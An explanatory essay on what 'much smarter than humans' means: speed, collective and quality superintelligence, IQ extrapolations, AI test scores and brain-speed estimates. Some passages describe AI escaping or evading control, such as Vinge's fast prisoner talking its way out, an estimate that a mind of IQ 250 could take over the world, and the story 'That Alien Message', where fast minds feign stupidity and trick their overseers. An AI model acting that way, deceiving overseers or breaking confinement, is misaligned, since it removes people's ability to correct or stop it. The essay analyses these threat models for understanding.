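# What "much smarter than humans" could mean: a higher IQ or a faster Manhattan Project

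## Three ways to be smarter than a human

Superintelligence usually means an AI far better than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. People who warn about it often speak more loosely of AI that will be "much smarter than humans", a phrase that can mean very different things. One is an AI like a person with an IQ of 200, a score almost nobody has, who might have an idea that nobody else would have had. Another is an AI like a Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, that finishes in a week. Such a project may include nobody with an IQ of 200, only thousands of competent people working very fast, but it would still have a bomb ready before the outside world had discussed whether it should. A third is one ordinary mind that runs thousands of times faster than a brain.

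People may get more or less warning, and have different ways to respond, depending on which of these three kinds of intelligence they face. Writers on the subject took about fifty years to give the three kinds separate names.

### From Good to Bostrom

Most later writers start from the definition that the British mathematician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell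 them how to keep it under control, a condition that some quotations of the passage leave out.

Good compared the machine with a single person, the cleverest there is, and left open how it would surpass that person. He also wrote that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and humans the advantage in imagination, so he evidently saw speed and inventiveness as separate qualities. A machine with enough of either could meet his definition.

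In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) treated faster thinking as a separate form of superhuman intelligence, which he called "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a thin data link to the outside, held by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would pass in about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that within a few such years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

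"Strong superhumanity" would take more than running a human-equivalent mind faster. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he gave the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. He clearly did not expect a thousand dog years of this to produce a single human insight, though he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

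The question is a good argument that speed cannot supply an ability that is missing altogether. The argument is weaker for a mind that starts at human level, because humans can write things down, do mathematics and build on earlier results, which adds up to a great deal over a thousand years. The remark about rewiring also matters because engineers can edit software in a way that nobody can edit a dog. A fast enough AI might do the editing itself, and could then turn extra speed into extra ability.

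The idea of an organisation that outthinks its members recurs in Vinge's essay, though he had no separate name for it. One of his routes to superhuman intelligence was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. He also listed copying and merging pieces of a mind among the essential features of strong superhumanity, which sounds as much like a new kind of organisation as a cleverer individual. Later, in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) similarly distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence.

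The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the words "much smarter" into the definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from scientific creativity to social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom deliberately left its form open, and a draft from December 1997 allowed for one digital computer, a number of connected computers, or cultured brain tissue. The third chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* split the idea into speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

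### Speed, collective and quality

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote Bostrom's three definitions word for word.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". For example, a person working at ten times normal speed would look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time.

A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Election counts are a modest example of how numbers help. Thousands of people can count in one evening what would take a single counter years, because the work divides neatly. Bostrom sets a much higher bar. Companies and scientific fields are already collectives of minds, so on a natural reading a collective superintelligence has to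 far outperform those too.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". For comparison, an adult can work out whether a family can afford a mortgage, which a four-year-old couldn't do even with more time or many other four-year-olds to help.

A system with a speed advantage does the same thinking as a human in less calendar time. A system with a collective advantage gets more done because many minds or copies work together. A system with a quality advantage solves problems that a human could not solve even with more time. A system can have any of these advantages to a lesser degree without being a superintelligence.

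"Could not" here has to mean "could not in practice". Someone with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so in principle a human could reproduce whatever a quality superintelligence computes. The work might take longer than the sun will last, and the person doing it would not understand the result. The border between quality and extreme speed is therefore less sharp than the names suggest.

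*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares ten times the speed with ten times the people. Ten people looking for the same fact find it only a little sooner than one. More people help when a task splits into parts that can be done at the same time, but communication adds overhead and no individual works faster, so a single fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable group. A group's varied knowledge and approaches seem to be an exception, but according to the notes, one fast mind could try the varied approaches one after another. This seems right if the mind can vary its approach, but a mind with a blind spot would keep it at any speed, as would a group of its copies.

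Organisations can also be slow even when their members are quick. If somebody steals chewing gum from a large shop, an employee reacts only as fast as any individual would. The company as a whole contributes only what it worked out months or years earlier, such as the procedure for dealing with thieves.

Bostrom's main support for quality superintelligence is the gap between humans and other animals. A sceptic can object that a lone human doesn't build rockets any more than a chimpanzee does. That takes a society of millions with schools and libraries, so part of the gap may be collective. Bostrom replied that isolated hunter-gatherer bands have skills well beyond those of other animals, even though they don't belong to a large civilisation. But even a small band inherits techniques from earlier generations, so his example weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

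Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one, and a large enough organisation could do the same. He therefore distinguished direct reach, the tasks a system can already do, from indirect reach, the tasks it can do after first building something else. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach.

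### How high people set the bar

Current definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in whom the AI has to beat. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On the book's companion site, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) distinguishes two levels. "Superhuman" AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and finding out what is true, though it might be only mildly better, and top humans might still win at a few tasks. "Superintelligent" AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete in any domain of practical importance. The book mostly uses the two words interchangeably, except in its takeover story, where the AI starts at the superhuman level. Yudkowsky and Soares think that level may already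 be enough to cause human extinction, so their warning also applies to AI that is not yet superintelligent.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at Google DeepMind, counts a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, refers to AI that can significantly outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each human separately or everybody at once, and outperforming everybody at once is far harder.

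Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI, gave an example that fits the harder test in September 2026. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he said that an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count as superintelligence. He also said that people are getting very close to being outsmarted. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. The two disagree about the facts, but part of their disagreement may come from using different measures, since an AI can outsmart people at many particular things without matching the breadth of one person.

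The word "superintelligence" is even less informative on its own now that US government usage has, since September 2026, stretched it to AI in general. The *Super intelligence* page of NIST, the federal standards agency, lists the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI of any level.

### Alignment, agency, prediction and control

Vinge's prisoner troubles the masters for several reasons at once, and researchers on AI safety have a word for each.

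The prisoner wants something that the masters do not want, so the two are poorly aligned. Alignment is the match between an AI's aims and those of the people responsible for it, and it can be partial. An AI might share people's aims on most tasks, share only some of their values, or give their aims little weight relative to its other aims. Good's 1965 condition that the machine be "docile enough" is close to a requirement for alignment.

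The prisoner also holds on to the wish for years, plans around it and takes the first step unasked. Agency consists of lasting goals, long plans and initiative, together with the power to act. A pocket calculator has none, a chatbot that answers a question and stops has little, and a system that works for days on a project it devised has a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AIs to pursue their own goals stubbornly, because stubbornness is useful for a wide range of tasks. Their claim is about how people will train AIs and what the training will reward, and it does not follow from speed, numbers or brilliance alone. An AI could therefore in principle be very capable and still have limited agency.

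Prediction includes both knowing roughly what an AI will be able to achieve and knowing the particular steps it will take. People can have the first without the second. For example, the masters may feel sure that the prisoner will try to get out but have no idea which piece of advice will lead to the escape.

Control is people's ability to notice, stop or correct what an AI does, whatever the AI wants. The walls of the house and the thin data link are attempts at control. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely if they confined them physically or bound them with rules. Vinge took the rules to mean ones that designers build into the machine's mind, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which is nearer to alignment than to control. He expected confinement to fail because the prisoner has years to think for every minute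 of its masters' time. He also expected rules to fail, because any strict enough to be safe would make the machine visibly less able than an unrestricted one, which competitors would then build.

These two arguments are independent. The first, as Vinge tells it, depends on speed, so a prisoner who was brilliant but thought no faster than the masters would require a different argument. The second is about rivalry between builders and applies whether the system is fast, large or brilliant.

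### Why separate forms that arrive together

Real systems mix the three forms. A language model, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, can take in several books within seconds, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and its operator can run many copies of it in parallel, which combines speed with numbers. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the copies also have ideas that no human would have had, because a fast system with many copies may reach a surprising result through insight or through an enormous number of ordinary attempts.

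*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that separating the three forms is pointless. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could achieve all of them, so on this view AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and the jump from one to the other is very fast by definition. But a definition cannot settle how many months or years a system needs to turn one advantage into another. If that takes a decade, people will spend the decade with a system whose direct reach is still uneven, and the form it has during that time will determine what they can check and stop.

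The forms also require different safeguards. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed to make a general AI safer by capping its operations per second and its working memory at roughly human levels, which would rule out a speed superintelligence. They acknowledged that the capped machine could think at human pace and still be qualitatively superintelligent, so they had to assume further limits in its software. They also had to assume that something would stop it from buying more computing power online.

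## A mind with a higher IQ

A mind that works at human pace but solves problems no human could solve has an advantage only in the quality of its thinking. People often quantify this advantage by imagining an AI "with an IQ of 300", but IQ scores much above 195 have no meaning until somebody builds a new scale.

### What an IQ score is

An IQ score is a person's rank among people of the same age. The makers of a test give it to a sample of people, usually from one country, put the results in order within each age group, and map that order onto a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who does better than about 84% of the population gets 115, which is one standard deviation above the mean, and a person who does better than about 98% gets 130, which is two above.

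High scores become rare very quickly. The table applies the curve to a world of eight billion people.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score | Expected number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
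| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

The expected number of living people falls to one at an IQ of about 195, so there is probably nobody to rank much above that. Something over 100 billion people have ever been born, so all of history should have produced one or two with an IQ of 200. An IQ of 300 would be a 1 in 10^40 event. Test makers have to extrapolate at much lower scores, because a sample of a few thousand people will most likely contain nobody at 160.

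A rank also doesn't show how far apart two competitors are. A car in a marathon would finish one place ahead of the best runner whether it drove at 30 kilometres an hour or 200.

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* runs into this limit when it grades AI by rarity. It estimates how rare a human who matches the machine at mathematics would be, then converts that rarity to an IQ using the normal curve. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, and about one American every two years gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That makes a perfect score a 1 in 8 million achievement, or a "Math-IQ" of 177. The essay reports that two AI systems got perfect scores in 2026 and concludes that their Math-IQ is at least 177. The method can give only a lower bound for them, because nobody can get more than full marks. It also treats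 everyone who never entered the contest as unable to get a perfect score, which makes that ability look rarer than it is.

*Measuring ASI* proposes that when human-normed tests can no longer measure an AI, the AI should write a test for humans. If experts cannot answer the questions but can easily check the answers, the AI is ahead. Readers objected that it is easy to write such questions without being clever, for example by scrambling a message with a standard one-way code and asking for the original.

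### What extra ability is worth among people

There is good evidence that more ability keeps helping people within the range where the ranking works. Much of it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests were too easy to tell very able children apart, so his team gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for pupils about five years older. Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski of Vanderbilt University later took over the study, which has followed about 5,000 people, some for more than forty years.

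Most of these children were in the top 1% for their age, which corresponds to an IQ of about 135 or more. About twenty years later, the top quarter of this group had more doctorates, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities than the bottom quarter. The researchers also followed 320 people who, before they turned 13, had scored at a level that only 1 child in 10,000 reaches, an IQ of about 156. By the age of 38, about 44% of them had doctorates. These results are strong evidence against the claim that extra intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120.

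The kind of ability mattered as well as the amount. Nearly all the children were far above average at both mathematics and verbal reasoning, but those who were better at mathematics tended to end up in science and engineering, while those who were better at verbal reasoning more often went into the humanities or law.

This study is a weak basis for forecasts about AI. Children entered it through talent searches, so they probably had attentive schools or parents, and high scorers may also have had more drive. Doctorates and tenured posts are competitive, so a slight edge in ability can make a large difference to people's careers even if it makes little difference to what they can work out. Most importantly, the study covers a range of perhaps 25 or 30 IQ points at the top of one species, whose members all have similar brains. The benefits show no sign of leveling off within that range, but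 the study has no data on what happens 100 points above it.

### How small advantages multiply

The software engineer Steve Newman offers a reason why a modest gain in ability might produce a large gain in results. In *Intermediate Superintelligence* he describes a complex project as a set of tasks that people break into smaller and smaller subtasks until each step is simple enough to do. A less able worker makes a clumsier plan, with more steps, and takes longer on each one. If there are twice as many steps and each takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long.

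Smaller differences multiply in the same way when a project has more levels. Suppose a strong engineer splits a project into four parts, each part into four tasks and each task into four steps, which makes 64 steps. A weaker engineer needs five at every level, which makes 125. If the strong engineer takes an hour per step and the weaker one takes an hour and a quarter, they need 64 hours and about 156 hours. The weaker engineer needs 25% more at each of the three levels and 25% more time per step, and so takes 2.4 times as long overall. With eight such differences instead of four, the project would take the weaker engineer about six times as long.

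Newman illustrates the choice of plan with an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? One way to solve it is to work out each leg of the flight, 12 miles, then 2.4, then 0.48 and so on, and add up the infinite series. Someone who doesn't know the formula for the sum may never finish. The other way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to one story, the mathematician John von Neumann gave the answer at once, and then explained that he had summed the series. Newman admits that this is a little awkward for his theory, since a quick enough mind can solve the puzzle even with the worse plan.

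The multiplication also depends on the weaker worker doing worse at every level, which often won't be true. People copy good plans from each other, and for routine work the best plan is already in a manual. Newman therefore expects the largest effects on projects that are complex, difficult and new. Even there, some steps take a fixed amount of time, such as waiting for a large AI model to train. He does not know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive as people at AI research or a thousand times. The figure would be nearer three if progress comes from a steady run of small results that each need routine work first, and nearer a thousand if human researchers keep overlooking breakthroughs they could have made with the data they already had.

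### IQ points and computing power

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum on AI risk tried to extend the IQ scale beyond humans by tying it to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The contributor concluded that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of IQ points.

The argument starts from how AI models get better at a test. Their success rate usually follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. It rises from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows by a factor of 3 to 100, averaging about 10.

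Psychologists draw a very similar curve for people. In item response theory, a standard way of designing tests, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/s))

Here s measures how gradually the chance rises. On the IQ scale, going from 10% to 90% takes about 50 points on average, but it ranges from 25 to 70 or more depending on the question. The author roughly estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute does for an AI what 50 IQ points do for a person, with a range of 25 to 100 points.

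Under the formula, 50 more points raise a 10% chance of success to 90%. The odds go from 1:9 to 9:1, so every 50 points multiplies them by 81. Someone with a 5% chance of solving a problem would have about a 42% chance with 30 more points and a 99.7% chance with 100 more. But that person could also try 45 times, or find 44 equally able colleagues, and have a 90% chance that at least one attempt works, provided that the attempts are independent and somebody can recognise the right answer. A collective advantage can therefore substitute for a quality advantage when the gap is small. If a mind 100 points higher has an even chance of solving a problem, however, the same group would need about 4,500 attempts to have an even chance too, and each further 100 points multiplies that number by more than 6,000.

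The result for very high scores is the one that attracted attention. At 50 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 18 such increases. Effective compute for training leading models has grown roughly tenfold a year, so at that pace it would take about two decades, but growth would probably stall first. The author guessed that better chips might supply five more tenfold increases before running into physical limits, and better algorithms perhaps another five. The other eight would have to come from bigger data centres and more electricity.

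All of this is very sensitive to the exchange rate.

| IQ points per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases from IQ 100 to 1,000 | IQ reached from 100 after ten tenfold increases | Years to gain 100 points at one tenfold increase a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 | 350 | 4 |
| 50 | 18 | 600 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 1,100 | 1 |

The claim that scores like an IQ of 1,000 are implausible holds for only part of the author's own range. Such a score looks impossible on any ordinary extrapolation at the low end, but at the high end nine tenfold increases are enough to reach it, and chips and algorithms alone could provide them.

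The last column matters more for safety than the others. The author thought that a mind 100 IQ points ahead of its opponent would reliably win any contest it could choose, much as a gap in chess ratings predicts who wins, and that an IQ of 250 might be enough to take over the world. On this view, slow growth towards 1,000 is not very reassuring, because people could lose the ability to control an AI within one to four years of it matching them.

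Commenters disputed the basis of the argument. One said that the S-curves come from how people design tests. Nobody publishes a test that AI models already pass, and designers make tests hard enough that models take a while to pass them, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the curves are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and lopsided on an ordinary one, which makes the logarithm the simpler description. That is a fair reason to plot the curves that way, but it doesn't show that 50 points on a human test and a tenfold increase in compute are equivalent. The author agreed that nobody has properly run the obvious experiment of giving people and a range of AI models the same unpublished questions and comparing the width of the curves.

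Another commenter pointed out that small models trained to imitate larger ones use far less computing power, yet don't seem 30 to 100 IQ points less intelligent. The author answered that imitation is an unusually efficient kind of training, and that developers can focus it on the skills their customers want. A third commenter asked what higher scores would be worth. The author had no firm answer, but expected the first mind to reach a new level of difficulty to find many easy discoveries there, leaving fewer for later minds.

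The formula fits people badly. Two people 50 points apart do not have brains that differ tenfold in size or energy use. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) raised the same puzzle: each fixed step of improvement in an AI model requires multiplying its data or size by a constant factor, whereas humans differ a great deal with nearly the same equipment. One possible explanation, suggested in the forum argument, is that some brains use better methods or devote more of their neurons to abstract thought. If a better method can be worth 50 points without extra hardware, the same may be true of AI. Effective compute includes better algorithms, so tenfold increases might then arrive much faster than once a year.

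Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of about six tenfold increases in effective compute from better software in the first year after AI takes over AI research. At 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, that would add 300 points in a year, or between 150 and 600 across the estimate's range. But better algorithms can also be used to run more copies or to run them faster, so whoever runs the system has to divide the gains among quality, copies and speed. Raising quality may take a lot of computing power. By the forum author's arithmetic, the computing power that runs a million AIs with an IQ of 140 could instead run a little over three million with an IQ of 90.

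Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* suggests that improvement requires even more computation. It measures how well a model predicts text and finds that accuracy grows with roughly the 1/20th power of the computation used in training, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much. The two measures are not interchangeable, though, since a small improvement in predicting text can be the difference between failing at a task and doing it reliably.

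### How wide the human range is

If each tenfold increase adds 50 IQ points, about two of them cover the range from 55 to 145, which includes nearly everyone alive. An AI that improves at recent rates would cross that range in about two years. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out an older argument about whether the crossing should take a day or half a century.

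Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people wrongly picture the gap between an average person and Einstein as about equal to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. He said the gap between the two people is trivial by comparison when measured by neurons, brain structure or the evolutionary work involved. An AI might therefore take a decade to get from mouse to chimpanzee and a day to get from average person to Einstein. Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress, found the opposite in the records. Chess programs, for example, took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

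Alexander considered several explanations. Grace proposed that harmful mutations make some brains work less well than others, and that because it is easy to make a machine worse by breaking a part, we can infer little from the differences among people about how hard it is to build a better brain. Alexander thought this didn't explain the main puzzle, because the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He also considered that brains might be so specialised for things like movement that people play chess through a slow workaround, and that an AI might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average performance falls within the human range.

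His last explanation was that Yudkowsky's picture is wrong and the human range is enormous. The difference in size between two blue whales can be greater than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant, and humans may be to intelligence what whales are to size. AI would then have a long way to go between the lowest human level and the highest. It would also mean that evolution greatly increased intelligence in a short time once it had the right design, and engineers might be able to do the same.

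One reader offered a more mundane explanation, that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, so nobody holds one in adding up spreadsheets. I. J. Good's remark about routine calculation hints at the same explanation. It probably accounts for part of Grace's pattern, since a long period of close competition makes a game worth recording.

### AI scores on human tests

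IQ tests of recent language models measure the crossing directly, though crudely. The website TrackingAI, run by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives models two such tests. The first is a public puzzle test from Mensa Norway, whose answers the models may have seen in training. Models from xAI and OpenAI shared the top score on this test, 145, in April 2026, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026).

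AI models score lower on an offline IQ test, whose questions have never been on the public internet, than on the public Mensa Norway test. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3, a 2025 model, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. The 20-point gap suggests how much familiar questions can help, though the tests may also differ in difficulty.

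AIgazine's *AI models hit 98th percentile as new offline test shows Mensa-level scores* puts the best offline score at 92 two years before a model first reached the 98th percentile, which is an IQ of about 130. In the latest offline figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has 130 and the smaller Sonnet has 113. The best score has therefore risen by 15 to 20 points a year, much less than the 50 in the forum argument. If that rate is taken at face value and effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching an IQ of 1,000 would take 45 to 60 tenfold increases. The author treated the rate as a lower bound, because an AI finds some questions on a human test much easier than people do and others much harder, so its total score rises slowly even if it masters each type of question quickly.

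The same unevenness makes the total scores hard to interpret. Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues gave 18 language models a test with 14 kinds of question, as Petrova (2026) recounts in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text and 103 on pictures. None got more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles right, and all scored zero at counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern. A person with an IQ of 125 would hardly ever have such an uneven profile. The models tested were of the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones do much better on these tasks.

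IQ is useful only if skills go together. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and psychologists call the common element the general factor, or *g*. This is why an hour of puzzles can help predict how someone will do at school or at work. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell describes how poorly this carries over to AI models. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that models did substantially worse on simple arithmetic problems when the text included an irrelevant detail that people who can do the arithmetic can usually ignore, such as some of the kiwis a man picks being smaller than average.

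A program can also do well on an IQ test without any general ability. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe reported that a student project, a program of about 960 lines, beat the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised a few common types of question, guessed at the rest and could do nothing else.

The missing property is called measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in two groups. *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI with human tests, explains how to check for it. Researchers fit a statistical model of how each answer depends on the underlying trait, once for people and once for AI models, and compare the fitted parameters. If the parameters differ, equal scores do not imply equal ability. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare groups of people. For example, a vocabulary test normed in one country can badly underrate people from another.

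A newer site called AI IQ converts results on AI benchmarks, rather than human IQ tests, into IQ points and averages them over four areas. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports that the site's makers calibrated the difficulty curves for this conversion by hand. The scores may rank models sensibly, but the number of points between a model and a person depends on how the makers drew the curves. The average also hides the unevenness in a model's abilities, which a user would most want to know about.

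### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks a better test would not help. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If it were, he says, zoologists could rank the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects AI to include many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things. He also says engineers always face trade-offs, so no single mind will be best at everything, just as no machine beats an average person at every physical task.

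One mind can be better than another on every dimension that matters, so Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. He is right, though, that a single number leaves out most of what matters about a mind. An adult is clearly smarter than a toddler, even if psychologists could not agree on how to combine memory, language and planning into a score. An AI also doesn't need to be better than humans at everything. Machines took over most heavy work, though no single machine could do everything a labourer does.

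Gabriel Alfour raises a more practical objection in *There is no IQ for AI*. He thinks a vague belief in an "AI IQ" leads people to imagine danger as a threshold on a single scale, which AI will visibly reach one day. Commenters replied that one common factor accounted for 85% of the differences in performance across 1,232 language models on a public leaderboard. One commenter cited a claim that this makes *g* about twice as strong in language models as in humans. But these models range from tiny to very large, and a larger model with more training tends to be better at everything, much as fifteen-year-olds beat five-year-olds at every sport. A strong common factor therefore helps to rank models against each other but does not put them on the same scale as people.

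*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* illustrates the difference with an imaginary "football quotient" test that has a written part and a physical part. Scores on the two parts may well be correlated among American adults, but a language model could get full marks on the written part even though it has no body and can't attempt the physical part.

The number of dimensions intelligence has also affects the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Nick Bostrom of switching between meanings of "intelligence". It says he means the whole range of human mental abilities when he argues that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI, but a single quantity that feeds its own growth when he argues that its intelligence would then grow faster and faster. If intelligence is a set of separate skills, the critic says, there may be no such quantity,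 and each skill might need its own improvements.

A reader of the critique replied that an AI could improve several skills at once. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* likewise thought that the explosion argument is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of skills. This seems right as long as the skills needed for AI research are among those that improve, but people should then expect uneven abilities along the way. The forum author who tied IQ to compute thought an AI of the early 2030s might have an effective IQ of 300 to 500 in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check its own answers and so produce endless training material. The author thought the same AI might be much less impressive in geology or urban planning, where new data has to come from the world.

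## One mind running thousands of times faster

A mind that is only faster than ours has ideas sooner, but an ordinary person could have had any of them with enough time. The best-known attempt to imagine how useful this speed would be is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans are the fast minds.

### Humans as the fast minds

The story is set in a world where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, as seen from Earth, the stars begin to change one at a time, about a second apart, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as a string of ones and zeros and put almost all of Earth's combined brainpower into decoding it.

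The string forms a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. All 4,194,304 bits take about a month and a half to arrive, and then the stars stop for ten years. Scientists use the time to narrow the possibilities to two theories. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to favour the picture theory, because they fit the same objects after a small movement. The third grid shows how the movement is changing, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

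The grids are frames of a video, and people have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a handful of them. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite hypothesis. He accepts that limited data restricts what anyone can infer. On average, each additional bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But at that rate four million bits could single out one possibility among 2^4,000,000, so the limit is far beyond anything people achieve.

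The blogger titotal wrote an essay on whether a superintelligence could derive general relativity from webcam footage of a falling apple. One problem is that Newton's theory is much simpler and fits the apple's fall just as well. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions for the fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little to see in a webcam picture about a thousand pixels high. With more time to think, a superintelligence could consider general relativity as a hypothesis, but these frames would give it no reason to favor that theory over Newton's. Yudkowsky's own account of the limit allows for this, since he says data carry no information about anything they are uncorrelated with. Thinking faster therefore helps most when the evidence already exists but nobody has worked through it.

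In the rest of the story, people realise that the senders are running our universe as a simulation and are not very bright. After a million years the senders finally explain how to reply. People pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the senders' internet, work out the local equivalent of protein chemistry and trick somebody into mixing the contents of some vials, which produces tiny machines that people control. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for people, so people think about 60 billion times faster.

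The humans have other advantages. A whole planet of people is working on the problem, and the humans guess that the senders' Einsteins would be like human undergraduates. According to the last line, the humans were smarter as well as faster. The story therefore doesn't test speed alone. A fairer test would give half a billion years to one of the senders.

### The 10,000-fold estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a much smaller speed-up for real hardware in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on their book's companion site. Transistors, the switches in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares put the fastest neurons at about 100 spikes a second, which makes a transistor at least ten million times faster. They then suppose that doing the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row:

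1,000,000,000 operations per second / 1,000 operations per spike = 1,000,000 spikes per second

1,000,000 / 100 = 10,000 times human speed

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the figure of 1,000 to avoid underestimating the brain. In the simplest model, every neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. Such a machine could run at the full speed of its transistors, but it would probably be too crude to think like a person, because real spikes vary in strength and shape. It also couldn't learn. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow for a spike whose strength depends on 999 separate interactions along its path, each affected by the one before. They count only operations that must happen in sequence, because a chip can do the others in parallel without taking longer.

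The allowance doesn't cover the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Researchers have no agreed figure for that, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand operations in sequence. The estimated speed-up depends on this guess. If one spike took 100,000 operations, the speed-up would be 100 times, and if it took ten million there would be none. Some neurons can also fire several hundred times a second in short bursts, which would reduce the estimate to a few thousand times.

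The calculation gives good reason to think that human-style thinking at thousands of times human speed is physically possible with components that people already make. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim more than that. The calculation doesn't show how to build such a mind or how fast any existing system is. Real computers spend much of their time moving data, and today's AI models don't imitate the brain spike by spike, so people have to measure how fast AI agents work.

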